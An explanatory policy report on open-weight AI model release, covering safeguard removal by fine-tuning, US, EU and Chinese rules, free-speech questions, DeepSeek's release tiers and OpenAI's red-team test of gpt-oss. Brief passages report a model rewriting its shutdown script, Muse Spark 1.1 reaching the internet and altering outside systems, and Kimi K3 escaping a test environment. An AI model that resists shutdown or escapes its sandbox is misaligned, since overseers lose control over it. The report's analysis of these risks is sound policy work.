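# Restrictions on releasing open-weight AI models: their effect on misuse and on the security of closed models

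## What open-weight release means, and what a provider of a closed model can still control

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine what it outputs for a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and people can use the model only through an app, a website, or an application programming interface (API) that the developer controls. An API lets other programs send requests to the model, but people in the field often use "API" to mean the whole hosted service as well.

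The dispute over open weights concerns the most capable models. A person who downloads one can remove the safeguards its developer added to keep it from helping with crime. Some people therefore want stricter testing before release, while others want to exempt open-weight models from duties that closed ones carry, such as reporting to regulators. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than a hundred experts, describes both positions and recommends neither.

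### Weights and fine-tuning

An open-weight release distributes a very large set of numbers, called weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at any one time. At one byte per weight, the model takes up about 816 gigabytes. Meta runs it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

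Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that cost but still has to pay to run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced the processors for Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, at $200,000 or more, and argued that a model can be available to everyone yet inaccessible to most people. Many people who use open-weight models therefore pay hosting companies to run them.

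Fine-tuning is further training, on a much smaller set of examples, that adjusts a model's weights to change its behaviour. A firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, or a university might adapt it to a language with few speakers. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, adjusting every weight of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 3.25 terabytes of memory, roughly four times what it takes to load the model at its original precision. Less demanding methods train only a small number of added weights and leave the original weights unchanged.

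Developers use the same technique for safety. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests largely through training near the end of its development, on examples of requests and suitable replies. Someone who has the weights can train the model to comply instead.

### Degrees of openness

There are several levels of access between a secret model and a fully public one. Bengio and colleagues give the following scale, slightly condensed here.

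| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own programs | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the provider's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download the weights, run them and change them | DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 |
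| Weights, data and code | Also study and repeat the training | BigScience's BLOOM |

Companies and journalists often loosely call open-weight models "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets people do largely what they like with it. Most AI developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard open-source definition requires. Mozilla also describes an exception, a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

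Licences also vary. The Chinese developer DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which permits almost anything, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open limits commercial use. Licence terms matter a good deal to companies' lawyers, but probably very little to criminals, who need only the weights.

### One harmful request, two routes

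Suppose somebody wants help writing software that will lock a hospital's files for ransom.

Anyone who wants to use a closed model needs an account. The provider can ask who they are, refuse them, or cap how many requests they send. A filter (a separate program, often a smaller AI model) can scan each request for signs of misuse and block it. If a harmful request gets through, the model has been trained to refuse it. If the model answers anyway, another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. The provider also keeps logs, which its staff can search for patterns that no single message would reveal, and it can ban the account. All of these safeguards except the trained refusal run on the provider's servers, so they are called service-side safeguards.

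Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who try to get round safeguards still succeed at a high rate. But someone attacking a closed model has to get past several safeguards, and a failed attempt leaves a record that the provider can act on.

When someone runs a downloaded copy of a model, the only remaining safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. The developer has no account to check or close and no logs to read. Some developers publish filters alongside their weights, which are useful to businesses that want them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can switch them off. Removing the trained refusals takes more effort, but an attacker may not have to do it themselves, because Casper and colleagues say that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight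 text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make the process laborious.

Developers have responded by building more of the protection into the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public. A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for someone to recover through fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues describe mixed results from this filtering. It sharply reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but one attempt on an OpenAI model did not work.

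One test gives a hint of how much a provider's safeguards add. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. The test measured misbehaviour by the model, and the safeguards might perform quite differently against a malicious customer, so the results don't transfer directly to misuse. They do suggest that testing the hosted service can make the downloadable model look much safer than it is. DeepSeek appears to have drawn that conclusion. A risk policy it posted on December 3, 2026 requires separate approvals for the hosted service and for the weights, though 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported the next day that the document had disappeared from the company's website.

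Open-weight release and closed access overlap somewhat. Companies that host open-weight models can keep logs and ban customers just as a closed provider can, but they can't stop a customer from running the same weights with another host or on their own hardware. A closed provider that sells fine-tuning gives up some control. Casper and colleagues note that several of the experiments in which fine-tuning broke a model's safeguards were run through such fine-tuning services. The provider can still inspect the training examples and withdraw the altered model.

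A provider of a closed model keeps this control only as long as nobody steals the weights. A thief who copied them could do everything that someone who downloads an open-weight model can do. The stolen model might also be more capable, and it might lack the extra safety training that some open-weight models get before release. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft.

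### What a developer gives up on release

A developer cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them, as it can a closed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights that August. Casper and colleagues, who make this comparison, report that users download the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that somebody saved.

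The developer of an open-weight model also cannot monitor its use. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about a model after releasing it, and to take messages through a contact channel. It could do little else. The provider of a closed model can count the abuse it detects, but nobody can count misuse on private machines, so a short list of known cases involving open-weight models could mean that such misuse is rare or that it is hard to detect.

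Finally, a closed provider that finds a weakness in its model can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version keep the flaw. Many users will want an update that fixes ordinary defects, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install one that makes misuse harder.

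Open weights let researchers and companies with modest budgets study a leading model, adapt it and find its flaws, and they let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Nobody can withdraw or quietly change the copies users hold. That permanence worries safety researchers, but it is also part of what customers want. Amazon (2026), in *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, explains its own release by saying that customers asked for control.

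### Who releases open weights

As of December 2026, the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models include DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax. The best-known European developer is Mistral, in Paris. The main US developers are Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which also makes most of the chips that AI runs on. In September, Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the site through which most of these models reach their users (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*).

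Few of these firms are entirely open or entirely closed. Meta released the open-weight model Muse Spark Open shortly after launching Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it keeps closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). DeepSeek runs a hosted service for the models whose weights it gives away.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. For each open-weight model, he found the first public closed model to score as high on a combined index of tests. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model from 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days.

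The three-month gap is an average, and the gap between open-weight and closed models varies widely by task. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, ahead of every closed model listed. On a benchmark of scientific work, it scored 35.7, compared with 70.2 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, no open-weight model scored above 21, while Fable scored 72.6. Whether three months is the right figure for misuse depends on which of these abilities a given crime requires.

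Open-weight models' share of traffic through Vercel, a company that routes requests to many AI models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to figures Gillin cites. Other companies' traffic may look different, but a restriction on open weights would now affect many legitimate users as well as any criminals it stopped.

Anyone proposing to restrict open-weight release has to answer three questions. Does the restriction reduce misuse, or do the people it targets find another way to do harm? Does it give providers of closed models more or less reason to secure their APIs? Who bears the harm that neither the restriction nor the APIs' safeguards prevent?

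## Government rules on releasing or using open-weight models

As of December 2026, companies in the United States, China and the European Union can legally publish the weights of advanced models. Governments impose conditions at different stages, such as training or use, and some officials and legislators want stricter rules. Who can evade a rule depends largely on which stage it covers. A rule on training has to be enforced against only a few companies, while a rule on using a downloaded model has to be enforced against everyone who has a copy.

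| Where the rule acts | Who must do what | Status | Who enforces it | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers that use a lot of computing power document and test their models | EU law, some US state laws, US federal bills | European Commission, state authorities | Train a smaller model |
| Publication | Developers show a model to the government before release | Voluntary in the US, for closed models only; bills would go further | Federal agencies | Publish from another country |
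| Hosting and download | Websites and cloud companies refuse to carry a model | Proposed in the US, not adopted | Commerce or Treasury Department | Use a foreign host or a private copy |
| Commercial use | Companies stop building on a model | Proposed in the US, not adopted | Treasury Department | Rename the model, or use it quietly |
| Export | Developers get permission before sending weights abroad | Draft rules in China | Ministry of Commerce | Serve foreign users through an API |

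### Training

Governments often decide which models to regulate based on the amount of computing power used to train them, because a developer knows that amount before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the developer is based. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. If it releases the weights under a free and open-source licence and describes how the model is built, it is exempt from the first two requirements. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't qualify, because the European Commission doesn't count a licence that limits commercial use as open source.

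Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is probably true of the leading open-weight models. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

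Some of these duties suit closed models much better than open-weight ones. The Commission can require a developer to recall a model or report incidents, but the developer has little ability to do either once the model's weights are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argued in *Beyond the Binary*, written for a Brussels think tank, that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for the risks of open-weight models.

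A developer can also stay out of the European market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models. European firms with legal departments had to heed the restriction, but it can't have done much to stop anyone else from downloading the files.

In the United States, the states acted before the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws rely on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are a developer's written plans for finding and limiting severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around such frameworks. In principle, a developer can publish and follow a framework and still release the model's weights.

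An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have been harder on open-weight developers. It would have required developers to build a "full shutdown" capability into their models, which started a debate about the effect on open-source development, since no developer can shut down downloaded copies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Rep. Ted Lieu's office has since announced a federal bill to require a kill switch, which would have the same problem if it covered published weights.

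Thresholds also miss small models, which are enough for some crimes. In its 2024 report on open weights, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out that people make AI-generated images of child sexual abuse with models well below the size that US policy then treated as potentially dangerous (chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*).

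### Publication

The NTIA report set out three options. The US government could restrict the publication of weights, for instance by banning it for some models, licensing the people who get access, or making developers widen access in stages as they learn about the risks. It could monitor the technology closely and prepare to act. Or it could leave open weights unrestricted, and perhaps even subsidise them.

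NTIA thought restrictions might make it harder to use biological models for weapons and might deny rival countries models to build on. But it warned that restrictions would slow safety research and push talent and investment abroad, and that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing models. It recommended monitoring without restrictions for now. Monitoring also has drawbacks, because the government has to pay for expertise across many fields and companies have to hand over information they would rather keep private.

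Two years later, the government began to review models before release. President Trump signed an executive order on June 3, 2026 that called for voluntary testing of advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify for testing, and lets the government classify the tests used to make that decision.

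On August 4 the White House showed AI companies its framework for carrying out the order. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks and excludes open ones, sources told Axios' *Scoop*. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the model is kept in a high-security environment, where even the developer's staff have limited access. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

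News reports differ on whose open-weight models are exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for American companies, while Nolan takes the exclusion to cover Chinese releases too. The difference matters little in practice, because only closed American models are up for review, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Either way, the US government would not review a Chinese open-weight model under this framework.

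The exclusion followed a campaign by Nvidia and other companies. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from testing (*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). During a safety test that a contractor had set up wrongly, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy asks why that should exempt it from the testing that the closed version needed.

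Government testers can strip out an open-weight model's safeguards themselves and measure what the model does then. This is the better reply to the common objection that testing such a model is pointless because criminals will remove its safeguards and so use a different model from the one tested. MacCarthy replies instead that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. That reply is weaker because a closed provider can still withdraw an altered model.

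Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Xinhua also reports that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply. It is hard to establish whether the administration has since extended the framework, partly because it kept the document secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished.

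The review of closed models seems to have become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. If open-weight models remain exempt, a developer can avoid the review by publishing its weights.

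### Bills in Congress

Three bills, none of which is law, would strengthen federal oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Both would therefore apply before any weights had spread, if their final definitions cover open-weight models.

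The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the least prescriptive of the three. The version that Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in July defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy and modify, which fits an open-weight release. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer offers a model. Such a change requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so a company that had sold a model through an API for six months would have to reassess that risk before releasing the weights.

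The July text applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit if they had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. Only those that had spent $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would face assessment by a licensed outside body. Amazon and Meta are well above those amounts, but a person who downloads their models and trains away the refusals is well below them.

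A definition in the July text of the bill excludes the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This exclusion is relevant to a common defence of open release, that the same information is available elsewhere. A developer could not use the exclusion by pointing to a rival's open-weight model.

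Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the July version of the bill left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version would let the government block such a release. An older bill, from 2025, covered open weights more explicitly, prohibiting deployment, "including open-source release", by any developer that did not comply with a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

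The SAFE AI Act's timing may matter as much as its wording. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If open-weight models stay about three months behind closed ones, they will have overtaken today's best closed models long before those measures start. The government could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately.

### Hosting and commercial use

Even if a government cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights, it can regulate domestic companies that host or build on them. American officials discussed doing this in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.

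Officials complained mainly about copying. According to MacCarthy, some suggested that they were about to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and there was talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, as Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, reported. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. The framework that left out open models appeared soon afterwards.

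The evidence that Kimi K3 was unusually dangerous was mixed. Researchers found that it had escaped from a test environment, but it had not broken into anyone else's systems. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American and British government testers rated the leading Chinese models significantly behind in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In any case, a ban that punished distillation would be a poor way to prevent misuse, because it would leave an equally capable American model on the same website.

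Sanctions would forbid Americans to deal with a listed company, and the Treasury would enforce them. But open-weight models are easy to disguise. A firm can fine-tune Kimi K3, rename it and sell the result, and a regulator would have to decide how much change makes it a different model. Large companies would probably avoid any model that might be covered, but a small company might not know which model its supplier had built on.

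China regulates the use of AI models more closely than their release. Its rules for AI services hosted in the country are detailed, especially on political content, and people pass through several identity checks to get online and reach a large audience. Webster suggests that officials have tolerated open weights because these controls give them less reason to fear that dissidents will use the models. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to lead Beijing to tighten its rules.

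### Export

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would have to register before exporting anything on the list.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises an explanation of the rules by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. China would ban the export of large models trained on what it calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". The list sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion weights, or abilities among the top ten in the world.

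Open-source releases would get a licence automatically, so developers could go ahead as soon as they had reported the release. The draft rules would not cover technology that is already public, so they would not affect models that foreigners have already downloaded. According to the account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to publish models and license them abroad.

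AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that, under the draft, deploying a restricted model overseas would count as an export, but providing access through an API would not. For example, a customer in Brazil could send requests to a model in China without a licence, but putting the same model's weights on a server in Brazil could require one. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as an attempt to control how the technology spreads without stopping it.

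The draft would probably prevent few open-weight releases for now, but it would give Beijing a register of such releases and a procedure it could tighten later, for example by ending automatic approval. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reaches much the same conclusion in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). The consultation closed on November 15, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final list by early December.

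American export policy has focused more on closed models than on open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 that controlled the export of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights. US export law generally does not restrict published information. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

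On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The department treated access to a hosted model as an export, while China's draft takes the opposite position. The department could get immediate results because one company controlled every copy.

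According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little to reduce domestic misuse. Another article in the journal argues that shutting down American open-weight development would lead governments, universities and start-ups to use Chinese models.

### Enforcing a ban

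Critics say a ban would come too late. The reporter Tony Peng wrote, "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes," in a passage that MacCarthy quotes to dispute. Peng expected an American ban to stop law-abiding companies and researchers while criminals abroad went on downloading.

MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These are all American companies that must obey American law. A ban would leave a dangerous model available only through illegal channels, which ordinary firms would not use. Governments ban guns, pirated films and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws.

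A ban on hosting would affect companies, as well as casual users who don't want to search for an illegal copy. It would do much less to stop a competent criminal group. Webster notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which would leave many users dependent on a cloud company. But a group that needs only one slow copy can use less hardware. Meta, for example, runs Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers. The group could also rent servers in a country that ignores the ban.

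MacCarthy's comparisons with guns, copyright and child sexual abuse material are less encouraging than they look. Confiscating a gun removes it, but confiscating one copy of a model's weights leaves any others in circulation. Copyright is a closer match, and decades of enforcement have made piracy less convenient without ending it. Laws against child sexual abuse material punish possession. A similar law for weights would criminalize researchers and companies that kept a model they had downloaded legally.

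A rule that applies before a model's weights are published avoids the problem of copies, because only the developer has the weights at that point. But it works only on developers the government can regulate, and several of the leading ones are in China. MacCarthy therefore wants the American and Chinese governments to cooperate, and would make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States. That would put some pressure on Moonshot and DeepSeek, which want American customers for their hosted services, but less on a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing in the United States.

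The US government can't stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, but the Chinese government can, as Webster points out. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

### The First Amendment

An American ban would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. The Supreme Court has never decided whether model weights are speech, but if they are, a law that required approval before a developer published them would look very much like prior restraint.

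The nearest precedent is a US rule from the 1990s that required a licence to export encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his code, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. Several groups that wrote to NTIA in 2024 argued that model weights should also be protected as speech.

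Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects the comparison between model weights and source code. Rozenshtein argues that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine, and a person can't learn what a developer thinks by reading 816 billion numbers.

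A Lawfare article on the other side argues that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because they model human expression. If they do count, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling need and went no further than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between, pointing out that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle is not a message from anyone at OpenAI but accepting that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

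Even people who doubt that weights are protected speech expect a licensing scheme to raise First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing system anyway.

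The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves to block a film, and to carry the burden of proof. The White House's August framework has a 30-day limit, but its key terms are undefined and its text is secret. These gaps may not matter much while the review is voluntary and excludes open weights, but a compulsory version that covered them would be much easier to challenge.

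Courts might be more likely to uphold rules on hosting. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or hosting a Chinese-controlled app. But the Court relied on the danger that China would collect data about the app's users. An American company that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers need not send any data to China, so the government would need a different justification, such as evidence that the model makes serious crimes easier to commit.

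## How developers decide whether to release weights

For now, the company that trains a model decides whether to publish its weights. Some companies have written rules for that decision, and OpenAI once attacked its own model to find out how criminals could misuse it. Other companies publish with little explanation. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

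### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek's 12-page policy of December 3, 2026 commits the company to open weights in general, but not for every model.

DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deception. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down.

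程 reports that, in each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of deception, distinguishing a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that has the tendency. Separating capability from tendency helps in assessing the risk of accidents, but it helps much less with misuse of open weights, because someone who fine-tunes a model can change its tendencies.

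Service-side safeguards aren't included in a model's weights, so DeepSeek has to test a model with those safeguards switched off before publishing its weights. It approves the API service and the release of the weights separately.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API. Based on the result, it assigns the model to one of three tiers. For models in the upper two tiers, the company carries out a "red-line analysis", which compares the remaining risk with outcomes it has defined as unacceptable.

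| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), consider a staged release, and get approval from its ethics committee |
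| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Document a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and get the committee's approval; otherwise keep the weights private |

The ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

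Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area. All the scores here are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Strongest closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 70 | 62 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 60 | 45 | L1 |

DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area, with no overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The three L1 results presumably can't make up for the L2 in cyberattacks, since anyone who downloads the model gets all of its abilities. DeepSeek would have to analyse the cyber risk and submit the release to its committee. In the meantime, it could offer the model through its API if it had approved that separately.

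If the committee found the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek could pause the release, publish a different version, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If further training raised the model's cyber score to 82, the model would move to L3, and DeepSeek could publish it only with a documented safety margin. Nobody outside the company knows how large that margin has to be, and 程 lists measuring it among the industry's unsolved problems.

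### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently a model refuses dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates measure the model as released, while a determined attacker will use an altered version.

While OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at the company acted as the attacker. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could collect specialist data and spend more than a million dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

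The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. It then complied with nearly all unsafe requests, and its general abilities did not suffer. Next they tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology, by training it on specialist tasks and improving its use of a web browser, and in cybersecurity, by training it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. In OpenAI's framework, a model has High biological capability if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere.

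The extra training clearly improved the model's results in biology. The altered model was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, which also included DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. It scored one point higher than o3, then a leading OpenAI closed model, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

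The training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The altered model's small gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and the model scored below o3. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early.

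OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability, and its internal safety group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was too. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model nearly matched the altered version. OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025. It already offered a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, that it treated as High in biology, so in effect it applied a lower capability limit to the open-weight model.

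OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for the study but not the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so the study may understate what a real attacker could do. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for steps in an attack. Even so, the study gives far better evidence about misuse than a refusal rate does, because it measures what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

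The comparison with o3 would no longer be reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's new closed model, Astra, "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by months, so some developer will probably soon have to answer OpenAI's first question about a model well above "High".

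### What later releases have done

Few developers have published a comparable test. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting one. The two companies may have tested privately, but outsiders can't tell. Meta had released its Llama 4 models earlier that year without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, as Özcan and colleagues noted in their previous report.

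American start-ups have not necessarily disclosed more. Thinking Machines released the full weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. The company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Later that month, the company described its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*: thorough testing, staged releases, help for defenders, and research into whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

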